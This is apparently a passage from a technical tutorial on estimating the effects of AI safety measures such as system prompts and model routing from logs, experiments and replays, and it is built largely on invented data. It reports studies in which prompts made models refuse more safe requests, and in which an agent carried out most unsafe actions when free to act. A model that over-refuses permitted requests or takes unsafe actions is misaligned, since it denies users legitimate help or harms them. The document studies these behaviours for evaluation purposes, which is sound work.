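η ≤ e(X) ≤ 1 − η.

In the invented log the propensities are 0.1 and 0.8, so strict overlap holds with η = 0.1. Overlap and strict overlap are equivalent when there are only a few kinds of task, but they can differ when a covariate has no upper or lower limit. Suppose a risk score follows one normal distribution among the prompted tasks and a different one among the unprompted tasks. However slightly the two differ, propensities get arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 at extreme scores but never reach either, so overlap holds and strict overlap doesn't.

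The margin matters because it limits how precise an estimate can be. Write v₁(X) and v₀(X) for the variance of the label with and without the prompt among tasks with covariates X, τ(X) for the effect among those tasks, and τ for the average effect. In a large log of n tasks, the variance of a well-behaved estimator that assumes nothing about how safety depends on the covariates is at least

(1/n) × E[ v₁(X)/e(X) + v₀(X)/(1 − e(X)) + (τ(X) − τ)² ].

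The propensities are in the denominators, so a few kinds of task with propensities near 0 or 1 can dominate the whole expression.

### Forbidden actions and rare ones

A structural violation of overlap occurs when an action is forbidden or impossible for some tasks. The law may require a company to refuse a whole category of requests, or a small model may be unable to accept long documents. In a practical violation, the action is possible but so rare that the log has few or no examples of it. The table shows how the invented log changes as the operator gives the prompt to more of the 4,000 high-risk tasks. The standard error, the typical size of an estimate's chance error, comes from the formula above.

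| Invented data: share of high-risk tasks with the prompt | High-risk tasks without it | Smallest standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 0.8 points |
| 95% | 200 | 1.5 points |
| 99% | 40 | 3.1 points |
| 99.9% | about 4 | 9.8 points |
| 100% | 0 | no estimate without further assumptions |

When 99.9% of high-risk tasks receive the prompt, the standard error of the estimated effect is larger than the true effect of +9.2 points. If exactly four high-risk tasks go without the prompt, there is a 13% chance that all four responses are safe. The analyst would then estimate that high-risk responses are 100% safe without the prompt and 80% safe with it, and that the prompt lowers overall safety by 6.8 points.

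More data would fix the practical violation, since a log a hundred times as long would have about 400 high-risk tasks without the prompt, but it wouldn't fix a structural one. The log alone can't always show which violation an analyst is facing. With a propensity of 99.9%, there is about a 2% chance that all 4,000 tasks get the prompt, and the log would then look the same as if a rule had required it. The analyst therefore has to read the rules and ask about exceptions. An outage that switched the prompt off for an hour may supply the missing tasks, provided its timing was unrelated to what users were asking.

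Some structural violations don't matter because nobody needs the missing comparison. If the law requires an operator to refuse certain requests, the operator has no use for an estimate of how safe the answers would have been. The analyst can leave those tasks out and say so. The estimate is then an average effect over the remaining tasks. D'Amour and colleagues point out that this generally differs from the average over all tasks unless the effect is the same for every task.

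### Which comparisons survive a mandatory prompt

Suppose the invented operator now adds the prompt to every high-risk task and still adds it to 10% of low-risk tasks. All 4,000 high-risk tasks then have a propensity of 1.

The log still gives the correct safe rate for prompting every task, 90.8%, because it includes prompted tasks at both risk levels. It doesn't determine the safe rate for prompting none, because it includes no unprompted high-risk tasks. Low-risk tasks contribute 0.6 × 96 = 57.6 points to that rate. High-risk tasks could contribute anywhere from 0 points, if all their unprompted responses were unsafe, to 40 points, if all were safe. The rate without the prompt therefore lies between 57.6% and 97.6%, and the prompt's average effect lies between 90.8 − 97.6 = −6.8 points and 90.8 − 57.6 = +33.2 points.

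| Invented data, with the prompt compulsory for high-risk tasks | Propensities required | What the log determines | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe rate if every task got the prompt | above 0 | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Safe rate if no task got it | below 1 | 57.6% to 97.6% | 81.6% |
| Average effect | above 0 and below 1 | −6.8 to +33.2 points | +9.2 points |
| Effect on the treated | below 1 | −17.1 to +69.8 points | +17.7 points |
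| Effect on the untreated | above 0 | +2.0 points | +2.0 points |

Estimating the effect on the treated requires only half of the overlap assumption. The analyst needs unprompted tasks of the same kinds as the prompted ones, but kinds of task that never get the prompt aren't part of the average, so their propensity can be 0. The effect on the untreated requires the other half, so the analyst needs prompted tasks of the same kinds as the unprompted ones, and a propensity of 1 is allowed. D'Amour and colleagues note that precise estimates require strict overlap on one side only, with propensities bounded away from 1 for the effect on the treated and away from 0 for the effect on the untreated.

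This is a problem for safety work because operators tend to require precautions where they see danger, and requiring a precaution removes the evidence needed to estimate its effect on the treated tasks. In the invented case, we can calculate the prompt's effect exactly from the log for the 5,400 low-risk tasks without it, where little is at stake, but we can learn almost nothing about its effect on the 4,600 tasks with it.

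If a share q of all tasks could never have gone without the prompt, the bounds on the safe rate without it are q apart. The range for the average effect is as wide as that share plus the share of tasks that could never have received the prompt. When a fixed rule decides every case, each task is missing one of the two actions, so the range is 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero. In the invented data, with the prompt on all high-risk tasks and no low-risk ones, it would run from −65.6 to +34.4 points. Logging more tasks makes the estimates of the endpoints more precise but doesn't narrow the range.

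An analyst can narrow the range with assumptions weaker than a full model. If high-risk tasks without the prompt are no safer than low-risk tasks without it, which seems plausible, the average effect is at least −5.2 points. If the prompt never lowers the safe rate on high-risk tasks, the average effect is at least +1.2 points. The second assumption makes the effect positive, but only by assuming the answer for the high-risk tasks, which are the ones in dispute. An operator who can replay a few hundred of the stored high-risk tasks without the prompt would learn far more than from either assumption.

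Evaluating a new assignment rule π requires that each task could have received the action the rule would choose for it, or P(A = π(x) | X = x) > 0. In the invented case, "prompt high-risk tasks only" meets this requirement, so the log still determines its value, but "prompt low-risk tasks only" does not meet it. *Optimal Policy Learning with Observational Data in Multi-Action Scenarios* (Cerulli, 2024) assumes that every available action has a propensity above some minimum for every kind of task. This stronger condition suits a search for the best possible rule, because finding the best action for each kind of task requires knowing how every action would perform.

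Estimating the difference between two rules requires less overlap than estimating the value of either one, because tasks that both rules treat alike cancel out. "Never prompt" and "prompt low-risk tasks only" both leave high-risk tasks unprompted, so neither rule's value can be estimated from the log. The difference between them still can be, and it is 2 points on the 60% of tasks that are low-risk, or 1.2 points overall.

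### Extrapolating from the tasks that did vary

Analysts often fill such gaps with a regression, sometimes without noticing. A model that predicts safety from risk level and action will return a figure for unprompted high-risk tasks even if its data included none, and that figure depends on the form of the model. D'Amour and colleagues explain that if the effect is the same for all tasks, an analyst needs strict overlap for only some of them and can apply the result to the rest. In the invented case, the prompt improves low-risk responses by 2 points, so an analyst who assumed a constant effect would report an average effect of +2 points instead of the true +9.2.

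"The same effect" can mean several things, depending on how the effect is measured. On low-risk tasks, the safe rate rises from 96% to 98%, which is a gain of 2 percentage points, roughly a doubling of the odds of a safe response, and a halving of the unsafe rate.

| Invented data: what the analyst assumes is the same for high-risk tasks | Implied high-risk safe rate without the prompt | Implied average effect |
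|---|---|---|
| The gain in points | 78% | +2.0 points |
| The change in the odds | 66% | +6.7 points |
| The halving of the unsafe rate | 60% | +9.2 points |

All three assumptions fit the log perfectly, so the log can't be used to choose between them. The last gives the true answer only because the data were invented that way. An ordinary linear regression makes the first assumption by default and a logistic regression makes the second, so two analysts who chose their regressions without much thought could report effects that differ by a factor of three.

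Extrapolation can also rank the actions incorrectly. Suppose the invented operator also sends some low-risk tasks, without the prompt, to a larger model. The larger model responds safely to 99% of them, compared with 98% of low-risk tasks for the usual model with the prompt, but it never gets a high-risk task. An analyst who assumes that this 1-point advantage also holds for high-risk tasks would predict overall rates of 91.8% for the larger model and 90.8% for the prompt, and would recommend moving all traffic to the larger model. If the larger model would respond safely to only 65% of high-risk tasks, perhaps because it is better at carrying out harmful instructions, its overall rate would be 85.4%, which is 5.4 points lower than the rate with the prompt.

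People usually restrict an action to certain tasks because they believe it works differently on the others. The log therefore lacks evidence on the tasks where the action's effect is most likely to differ from what the log shows.

A model can also predict outcomes accurately and still estimate an action's effect badly. Doutreligne and Varoquaux simulated patients with a treatment that lowers mortality mainly among the sickest, nearly all of whom receive it. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted the outcomes better than a linear model but gave a worse estimate of the treatment's effect. Its errors were concentrated on untreated patients in poor health, who were too few to affect its overall score. The linear model was wrong in detail but happened to extrapolate better to these patients. Simple models are not always better, though. In 77 other simulations, random forests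 did well except where the treated and untreated groups differed markedly, and there a simple linear model was preferable. A forest restricted to very shallow trees did worst of all.

### Why rich text strains overlap

Analysts have reason to record as much as possible about each task to support unconfoundedness, but each added covariate makes overlap harder to satisfy, because the action a task received becomes easier to predict from the covariates.

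Many features that are each weakly related to the action can together predict it almost perfectly. Suppose half of all tasks get the prompt, and the text of a task has many independent features, each present in 55% of prompted tasks and 45% of unprompted ones. Each feature is only weak evidence, since its presence multiplies the odds that the task was prompted by 55/45, or about 1.22, and its absence divides them by the same number. With 100 such features, a typical prompted task has 55 of them and a propensity of about 0.88. With 1,000 features, a typical prompted task has 550, and the odds that it was prompted are about 500 million to one.

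D'Amour and colleagues turn this around and ask how alike the two groups of tasks must be for strict overlap to hold. Let p be the number of covariates, and let μ₁ₖ and μ₀ₖ be the means of covariate k in the two groups. If half of the tasks get each action, strict overlap implies

(1/p) × Σₖ |μ₁ₖ − μ₀ₖ| ≤ √(λ/p) × √(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4).

λ is the smaller of the two groups' variances, each measured in the direction in which that group's covariates vary most. For independent covariates scaled to a variance of 1, λ is 1. With η = 0.1, the average difference in means can then be as large as 0.84 standard deviations for 10 covariates, but only 0.08 for 1,000. With 1,000 covariates, the two groups must therefore be almost perfectly balanced on the average covariate, which is close to what a randomized experiment would produce.

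The bound stops shrinking if a few underlying factors account for most of the variation in the covariates, because λ then grows along with p. The numbers in a text embedding are usually correlated, so the bound is probably looser for them than for independent features. Whether or not the covariates are correlated, strict overlap also means that no classifier can predict the action from them with an accuracy above 1 − η. In the original invented log, guessing "prompt" for high-risk tasks and "no prompt" for the others is right 86% of the time, so η can't exceed 0.14, and its actual value is 0.10. If a classifier that reads the full text of new tasks guesses the action correctly 99% of the time, η is at most 0.01. An analyst who drops tasks with extreme propensities may therefore have to drop nearly all the tasks. D'Amour and colleagues derived the limit on the share of usable tasks that Neubrander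 and colleagues later applied to embeddings.

Recording more about each task can be worthwhile even when it reduces overlap. In the version of the invented data with adversarial framing, adding a column for framing corrects the estimate from about +2.5 points to +9.2, but it also raises the propensity of 2,000 tasks from 0.80 to 0.95. The smallest possible standard error rises from 0.8 to 1.1 points, which is a small increase compared with the error of almost 7 points that the column removes. The analyst should weigh how much confounding each added column removes against how much it reduces overlap.

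How hard it is to satisfy overlap with many covariates also depends on how the operator chose the action. D'Amour and colleagues show that if the choice depends on the covariates only through some summary b(X), and strict overlap holds given b(X), then it holds given all of the covariates, however many there are. For example, a router might choose using only a risk score and a random number. Recording ten thousand words of context for each task can't push the true propensities to 0 or 1, because given the score, the words add no information about the router's choice. But the assumption also restricts the confounding, since a feature outside the summary can't influence the choice. This is easy to defend when the choice was made by software whose rules the analyst has read, but much harder when it was made by a reviewer who read the whole conversation.

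Estimated propensities can be extreme even when the true ones aren't. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, simulated actions that depended on a single hidden confounder, with good overlap by design, and gave the analyst many sparse features related to it. The estimated propensities clustered near 0 and 1, which they call an observational-level violation, and the share below 0.03 or above 0.97 rose with the number of features. By D'Amour and colleagues' argument, the true propensities given those features would have stayed within the original limits, so the extremes must come from the propensity model fitting noise. An operator who logs the true propensity when choosing each action avoids this problem.

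For analysts who don't have the real propensities, Zhang and Cai propose keeping only a small subset of the words. They look for a subset that leaves the errors in predicting the action unrelated to the errors in predicting the outcome, since leftover confounding would tend to link the two. The method assumes that some subset of the words holds all of the confounding. The check can rule out a subset but can't prove that one is adequate. Confounding spread over a whole passage, like the gradual build-up of a role-play, seems harder to preserve this way than confounding in a few words.

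Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, measure the trade-off between fidelity, which is how well a representation of the text predicts the outcome, and overlap, which is how moderate the resulting weights are. In Amazon reviews with a simulated outcome, they increased the number of word categories they adjusted for from two to nine. Overlap worsened, but fidelity improved by more, and the estimates moved towards the true effect.

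The second test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, with a clinical trial as the benchmark. One embedding, MPNet, had far worse overlap than two others with just as many dimensions, so overlap depends on more than the number of dimensions. Compressing MPNet to 200 dimensions improved its overlap with little loss of fidelity, and the estimate moved inside the trial's confidence interval. Seven attributes extracted from the posts by a language model also scored well on the combined measure of robustness. However, all the confidence intervals included zero, so the experiment is weak evidence about which representation is best. It does suggest that analysts should compare the overlap of several representations before looking at the effects.

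### When the action is part of the text

An analyst can keep a safety prompt out of the covariates, but some actions are properties of the text itself, like the positive wording that Neubrander and colleagues studied. An operator might use logged requests that were already polite or rude to estimate whether rewording rude requests politely before the model sees them would make its responses safer. Topic is a likely confounder, so the analyst wants to adjust for the text. But the full text determines whether a request is polite, so every propensity given the full text is 0 or 1, and overlap fails no matter how large the log is.

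Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, call such violations apparent because the analyst doesn't need to adjust for the whole text. Their example is how an email's tone, polite or rude, affects how quickly the reply comes. They divide the text into a part that depends only on the tone, a part that depends only on other properties such as the topic, and a part that depends on both. The first part can't confound anything, so the analyst can discard it, and the remaining text may no longer reveal the tone with certainty.

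Since nobody can separate the parts by hand, the method works through predicted outcomes:

1. Train a language model to predict the outcome from the text, with one output, Q(1, X), for polite texts and another, Q(0, X), for rude ones.
2. Replace each text by its two predictions, which keep whatever matters for the outcome and drop clues that matter only for recognizing the tone.
3. Estimate the propensity from those two numbers, and check that it stays away from 0 and 1.
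4. Combine the predictions and the propensities into an estimate of the effect.

Three assumptions replace the requirement of overlap in the full text. The text must divide into parts in the way described, the parts that remain must not determine the tone, and readers must always perceive the tone that the writer intended. The first assumption matters most, because the log has no polite text that readers perceived as rude. Q(0, X) for a polite text is therefore an extrapolation that only the assumed structure justifies.

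The method estimates only a controlled direct effect, which is the change in outcome when the tone changes but the parts of the text that depend on anything else stay fixed. If polite users also tend to explain why they are asking, and the explanation makes the response safer, the estimate leaves out the explanation's effect. The estimate suits an operator who plans to change only the tone, but it would mislead one who plans to ask users to write more politely, since they might start to explain themselves as well.

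Gui and Veitch train the outcome model to predict the action as well, so that it keeps confounding information. Imai and Nakamura (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, object that this can still destroy overlap, because a representation that predicts the action perfectly brings back propensities of 0 and 1. In their method, an open language model writes each text, or repeats an existing one word for word, and they save its internal representation, the numbers it computes along the way. A second network compresses these numbers into a smaller set that predicts the outcome under each action. They estimate the propensity only after this step, from the smaller set alone.

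They compared the methods on 0-to-100 ratings of political candidates' biographies, treating a military background as the action. Their own method estimated an effect of +4.9 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Their implementation of Gui and Veitch's method estimated +45.7, and all 5,291 of its propensities were below 0.01 or above 0.99. Nobody knows the true effect, but 45.7 points is hard to believe for one item in a biography. Because they were testing their own method and only 7% of the biographies mentioned a military background, other data might show a smaller gap.

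Imai and Nakamura's method assumes that someone could change the action without changing the confounding features, and that neither determines the other. They call this assumption separability, and it implies overlap. They also tested what happens when separability fails, using an action and a confounder defined by two topics that share words such as "college", "political" and "elected". Every method did badly, including theirs. For their method, extreme propensities were a warning sign that separability had failed. For the alternative method, they were a less reliable sign, because they also appeared when separability held but confounding was strong.

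Politeness probably comes close to satisfying separability, since an editor can soften almost any request without changing what it asks for. Role-play framing is more doubtful, because if the confounder is whether a request involves fiction, no one can remove the fiction and keep the role-play. Imai and Nakamura suggest having a person or a language model change only the feature in question, then collecting new outcomes and checking whether the estimated effect stays the same. In their setting, collecting new outcomes requires recruiting more survey respondents, but when the outcome is a language model's response, an operator can send the edited request to the model.

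### Overlap in features instead of texts

A similar problem arises when each text is a separate action. Reward models, which learn to predict which of two responses a person will prefer, train on prompts and responses that mostly occur only once. No log could contain every possible response to every prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace overlap in texts with overlap in latent factors, a small number of underlying features such as truthfulness, tone and topic. They require every combination of these features to be possible, but not every text. A truthful, informal answer about medicine then provides evidence about other answers with the same features.

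This approach requires an assumption called latent sufficiency, that the texts affect people's ratings only through the listed factors. If the list omits a factor that matters, the estimates can be biased, as they would be with a missing confounder. A longer list makes the assumption more plausible but creates more combinations to observe, so the factors are subject to the same tradeoff between unconfoundedness and overlap.

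Weak overlap between the factors measurably harms reward models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on simulated preferences that depended on two scores, truthfulness and instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the scores in training. In the full data set, that correlation was 0.63. They then tested the models on pairs in which the scores pulled in opposite directions. The models picked the preferred response 64.5% of the time when the scores had been uncorrelated in training, but only 57.8% of the time when the correlation had been 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell by less than two points, so an ordinary test set would hardly have revealed the problem.

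A second experiment used prompts from people testing a model's helpfulness and from others trying to provoke harmful answers. In the original data, raters judged the first kind of prompt only for helpfulness and the second only for harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three reward models on data with this pattern, then tested them on the missing combinations, such as the harmlessness of a response to an ordinary request for help. All three scored below 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Extra training to make one model's representation ignore the kind of prompt helped considerably when the training data included some of the missing combinations, but not when it included none. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that changes to the model have limited benefit, and that researchers should deliberately collect the combinations that don't arise in ordinary use.

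## Designing the assignment so that the assumptions hold

An operator who plans ahead can make unconfoundedness and overlap hold by controlling which actions each task gets, instead of having to argue later from an old log that they held. The strongest way is to run every task under every action. If that isn't possible, the operator can randomize the action on live tasks, or at least add a little randomness to a rule that would otherwise choose the action in every case.

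### Running every task under every action

In a crossed design, the operator runs each of a set of stored tasks several times under each action. Because every task gets every action, confounding is impossible and overlap can't fail. To compare two actions, the analyst takes the difference between their rates of safe responses on each task and averages these differences, without needing any covariates. Users never see the responses, so the operator can test dangerous requests without the safeguard, as long as any tools the model can call are simulated.

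Running a task more often improves precision, but only up to a point. Let pᵢ₁ and pᵢ₀ be the safe-response probabilities of task i with and without the prompt, and let τᵢ be the difference between them. With n independent tasks and K runs per action, the variance of the estimated average effect is

(1/n) × ( Var(τᵢ) + E[ pᵢ₁(1 − pᵢ₁) + pᵢ₀(1 − pᵢ₀) ] / K ).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this decomposition for language model tests, here adapted to paired data. The first term comes from variation in the effect between tasks, and only adding tasks reduces it. The second comes from randomness in the model's sampling and shrinks as K grows. For 1,000 tasks from the invented data, the standard error is 1.4 points with one run per action, 0.7 with five and 0.4 with 25, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.3.

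Comparing both actions on the same tasks also removes the variation in difficulty that they share. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a test with 164 programming questions. With one answer per question and no pairing, two typical models have to differ by 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. Pairing the answers by question and averaging over repeated runs reduces this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

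The analyst must not count repeated runs as separate tasks. Suppose an operator runs 100 invented tasks 50 times under each action, which gives 5,000 pairs of responses. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 points, when the correct figure is 1.1. The ratio of the true variance to the naive one is called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) takes from survey sampling:

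1 + ρ(K − 1),

where ρ is the correlation between results from the same task. Here ρ is only 0.04, but the design effect is still 2.9, so the 5,000 pairs are worth about 1,700 independent ones. Miller's remedy is to average the runs for each task first and then compute the standard error from the 100 averages.

Tasks can also be related, for example if they come from one user or one template, and the analyst then has to treat the group as a cluster. Miller found that doing this for a reading test, where many questions shared a passage, tripled the standard error. Software such as *evalci* (2026) handles this by resampling whole clusters. Clustered standard errors still tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50 clusters.

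Setting the temperature to zero reduces the sampling noise, but it also changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose the first word of a response determines whether it is safe. For the invented high-risk tasks, the safe option is more likely both with the prompt (80%) and without it (60%). At temperature zero, the model would choose the safe option every time under both actions, so the prompt would appear to have no effect. Miller advises against changing the temperature unless the aim is to study the model at the new setting.

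### An experiment with 72 system prompts

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used a crossed design to find out what system prompts change. They wrote prompts in eight families, each prioritizing something different, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests, asking for clarification or offering safe help. Each family had three levels of clarity: vague, explicit, and explicit with a fallback for uncertain cases. They worded each combination of family and clarity in three ways, which made 72 prompts, and added a condition with no system prompt. They tested 13 models on requests from existing safety benchmarks, using the same requests for every prompt.

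A prompt that makes a model refuse more unsafe requests may have improved its ability to tell them from safe ones, or may only have made it readier to refuse anything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated the two with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for similar problems. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

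discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F),

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones more accurately. A lower c means the model refuses more of both. The table gives partial η², the share of variation that each factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain.

| Factor | Discriminability | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
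| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Prompt clarity | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

The prompts mostly changed how readily the models refused. The average criterion, which is higher when models refuse less readily, was 0.553 under prompts that put answering first and 0.302 under prompts that put refusing first, and it was lower under the latter for all 13 models. As prompts became clearer, the criterion fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363, while sensitivity (d′) stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Prompt families also changed what the models did when they neither refused nor complied. For instance, prompts that asked for clarification raised the share of clarifying responses from 32.3% to 47.4%.

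At a d′ of 2.37, about the average, moving from the "answer" criterion to the "refuse" criterion raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81% and refusals of safe requests from 4.1% to 6.9%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the mix of tasks. If refusing is right for every unsafe request and wrong for every safe one, the change raises the share of correct decisions by about 4.5 points on a mix like that of the main refusal analysis, where about 71% of the 850 requests were unsafe. If only 5% of requests are unsafe, which is probably closer to ordinary traffic, the same change lowers that share by 2.2 points. A crossed design gives a valid estimate for the tasks it includes, but an operator who wants the average effect in deployment has to draw those tasks from deployment or reweight them to match.

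The experiment has some weaknesses in measurement. Ten of the models ran at temperature zero. The three most capable, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 requests each in the refusal analysis, although a comparison of all 13 models on 28 shared requests showed the same pattern. The judge was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which saw only the response. It agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105 responses, and on only 5 of the 27 that the rater called safe help. The statistical tests on the types of response treat 2.4 million responses as independent, though they come from only 3,370 requests. The finding about the criterion still seems solid because it recurs across models and subsets, but the figures for safe help are much less reliable.

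### What replayed tasks can't show

A replay is accurate only to the extent that it reproduces the original context. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 300 pairs of situations for AI agents, which are models that take actions through software tools. Each pair differed in a single fact that made the proposed action safe or unsafe, such as whether a policy allowed an upload, and the study measured how much this fact changed the model's response. Presenting the moment as a checkpoint, instead of letting the agent carry on, increased the measured effect in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 points.

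The difference was even larger when the models gave an explicit verdict instead of acting. GLM-4.7-Flash blocked 59.4% of unsafe actions when asked for a verdict, but took 98.3% of them when it was free to choose its next step. An operator who replays tasks through a simplified test interface could therefore get a precise estimate of an effect that doesn't occur in the product. The stored task has to include the tool descriptions, the earlier turns and everything else the model receives in deployment.

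Replays also end with the response, so they can't show whether a user would have rephrased a refused request, acted on dangerous advice or gone to another service. To measure outcomes like these, the operator has to vary the action for real users.

### Randomizing live tasks

If a random draw picks the action for each live task, the action is independent of the potential outcomes and of everything about the task or user that the log doesn't contain. Overlap holds as long as every action has a nonzero probability of being picked. We still observe only one outcome per task, so we compare groups of tasks rather than different actions on the same task.

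The assignment probabilities can differ by risk level. An operator might randomly give the prompt to 95% of high-risk tasks and 50% of low-risk ones. Unconfoundedness then holds only within each risk level. In the invented data, this experiment would produce safe rates of 87.9% with the prompt and 93.8% without it, a raw difference of −5.8 points even if the randomization were carried out perfectly. To get the true effect of +9.2 points, the analyst has to compare tasks within each risk level or weight them using the known probabilities.

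Withholding a safeguard that works will cause some harm, and the operator can estimate how much before starting. The next table assumes 10,000 invented tasks, with half of the low-risk ones getting the prompt. The extra unsafe responses are those beyond the number expected if every high-risk task got the prompt.

| Invented data: share of high-risk tasks without the prompt | Extra unsafe high-risk responses | Standard error of the average effect |
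|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 0.6 points |
| 20% | 160 | 0.8 points |
| 5% | 40 | 1.4 points |
| 1% | 8 | 3.1 points |

An even split is hard to justify here. Withholding the prompt from 20% of high-risk tasks instead of 50% avoids 240 unsafe responses and reduces precision very little. For some tasks, such as requests for help with weapons, withholding the prompt may be unacceptable at any probability. The operator then has to leave them out of the experiment and report the exclusion, or study them by replay. Another option is to keep the existing safeguard on every task and add a new one to some tasks at random. No user then has less protection than before, but the experiment shows only the effect of the new safeguard.

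Interference is a problem again with live users, since one user's tasks can affect each other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which is about trials that give people access to AI, recommends choosing the unit of randomization to fit the way participants affect one another. For a chat service, this usually means assigning each user to one action for the whole study, which increases the standard error. If each user sends ten tasks and results from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 10,000 tasks give about as much precision as 5,300 independent ones. People with several accounts can still receive both actions.

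The same guidelines warn about model updates during a study and participants who don't get or use what they were assigned. An operator can pin the model version and log both the action drawn and the action delivered. If a long conversation pushes the safety prompt out of the model's context, the analyst should still count that task with the prompted group, because dropping it would remove tasks with long conversations from that group only.

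### Adding a little randomness to a fixed rule

Many operators won't give up their routing rule for an experiment, but they may accept occasional exceptions. Suppose the rule adds the prompt to every high-risk task and no others. If the system does the opposite on each task with a probability of 1%, the propensity becomes 0.99 for high-risk tasks and 0.01 for low-risk ones, so overlap holds everywhere. Unconfoundedness also holds, as it does for any rule that uses only logged inputs and an independent random number.

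The system should calculate the probability of each action before the draw and log it with the task. The analyst then doesn't have to estimate these propensities later, and the log records changes that staff may forget, such as a week when the operator raised the random share to 5%. When a safety override forbids an exception for a task, the system has to log a probability of 0 or 1, not the usual 1%. Logging the probabilities of all actions, including those the task didn't get, lets the analyst evaluate other rules later.

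Giving an action a small probability slows learning. In the invented data, a 1% random share needs about 109,000 tasks to reach a standard error of 1 point, while an even split needs about 4,000. But the 1% share leaves only about 435 high-risk tasks without the prompt, compared with about 800 for the even split. Precision depends mainly on how many tasks get the rarer action, and with an even split many of the unprompted tasks add little. An operator with heavy traffic can therefore learn the same amount while exposing fewer people, if it can wait.

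Some operators will allow exceptions only for borderline tasks, such as those with a risk score between 0.45 and 0.55 when the threshold is 0.5. These exceptions provide good evidence about where to put the threshold, but none about tasks that score 0.95, where overlap still fails. Extrapolating to those tasks requires the kinds of assumptions that led to such different answers in the invented data.

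### Combining a small experiment with replays

Replaying tasks is easy but shows only what the model would write. Learning what happens to users takes a live experiment, which is usually small. Jin and Syrgkanis propose a design that combines both with an ordinary log. It suits outcomes that depend on the person as well as the text, such as whether a user is harmed by following an answer. A crossed design is enough for a label that a judge assigns from the task and response alone.

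The action, A, is the choice of model, though it could also be the choice of system prompt. X is the context, M is the model's output, Y is the outcome, and U is the user's hidden traits. In the log, users choose their own model, so U influences both A and Y. The experiment assigns models at random. The simulator can run any model on a stored context, but it returns only M, not Y.

In an invented example, half of the users asking a certain question are careful and half are careless. A general answer leads to a safe outcome 95% of the time for both groups. A detailed answer does so 90% of the time for careful users and 50% for careless ones. Model A writes detailed answers 80% of the time and model B 30%. Careful users choose model A 90% of the time, careless users only 10%. In the log, outcomes are safe for 87.8% of model A's users and 82.7% of model B's. If everyone used model A, 75.0% of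 outcomes would be safe, compared with 87.5% if everyone used model B, so the log ranks the models in the wrong order.

Jin and Syrgkanis make five assumptions:

1. In the experiment, the choice of model is random, so it is unrelated to users' hidden traits, both overall and within each context.
2. The simulator produces outputs with the same probabilities as the deployed model, and only outputs that could also have occurred in the experiment.
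3. Given the context, the output and the user's traits, the outcome has the same distribution in the log, in the experiment and after any later switch to a single model.
4. Given the context and the model, the user's hidden traits have no influence on the output.
5. The contexts in the experiment come from the population over which the analyst wants to average.

They also assume that the model affects the outcome only through its output. This assumption would fail if a model were slower or if its name made users trust it more.

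The proof is about a scoring rule r(x, m), the mean outcome in the experiment among tasks with context x and output m.

1. Because the model is random, knowing which one a user got reveals nothing about the user's traits, given the context. By the fourth assumption, the output reveals nothing more. Users who received output m in context x are therefore a typical mix of all users in that context, and r(x, m) averages over that mix.
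2. By the third assumption, r(x, m) would still be the mean outcome if the operator gave every user the same model.
3. By the second assumption, the simulator shows how often model a would produce each output. Averaging the scores over its outputs gives the model's value in that context:

 E[Y(a) | X = x] = E[ r(x, M) ], with M drawn from the simulator for context x and model a.

4. By the fifth assumption, averaging this over the contexts in the experiment gives E[Y(a)], the value of model a for the whole population.

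In the invented example, the experiment would show that detailed answers are safe for 70% of users and general ones for 95%. Replays would show that model A writes detailed answers 80% of the time, so its value is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 95 = 75.0%. For model B, the same calculation gives 87.5%.

The proof does not use the log. If the analyst took the scores from the log instead of the experiment, detailed answers would look safe for 77% of users, because careful people received more of them. A longer log would make that estimate more precise without removing the bias. The log can still help reduce random error. In practice almost no output occurs twice, so the analyst has to fit a statistical model that predicts outcomes from text, and a few hundred experimental tasks may be too few for that. A large log can provide a first version of the scoring rule, or a compact set of features, which the analyst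 then corrects with the experiment.

Jin and Syrgkanis write that identification requires both the simulator and the experiment. This seems too strong for the models in the experiment, since random assignment already makes each model's mean outcome a valid estimate of its value. The simulator adds precision, because outcomes from every model in the experiment help score each model's outputs. The theorem covers only models that took part in the experiment, but the same argument appears to work for a new model or safety prompt whose outputs resemble ones already scored. An operator could then evaluate the new model or prompt before any user receives it, which would be the design's most valuable use for safety.

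### How much the logs helped

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of fitting the scoring rule. Their main test used 48 news articles and 20 summarization systems, with a language model judge scoring the summaries. They measured regret, the average loss from using the system a method recommends for an article instead of the best system for that article. The table covers 48 settings, which differ in the strength of confounding, the amounts of data and the definition of the reward.

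| Method | Use of the log | Average rank | Regret above the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Pools the log with the experiment, with a weight tuned on the experiment | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Uses the log alone | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | Ignores the log | 2.90 | 8.8% |
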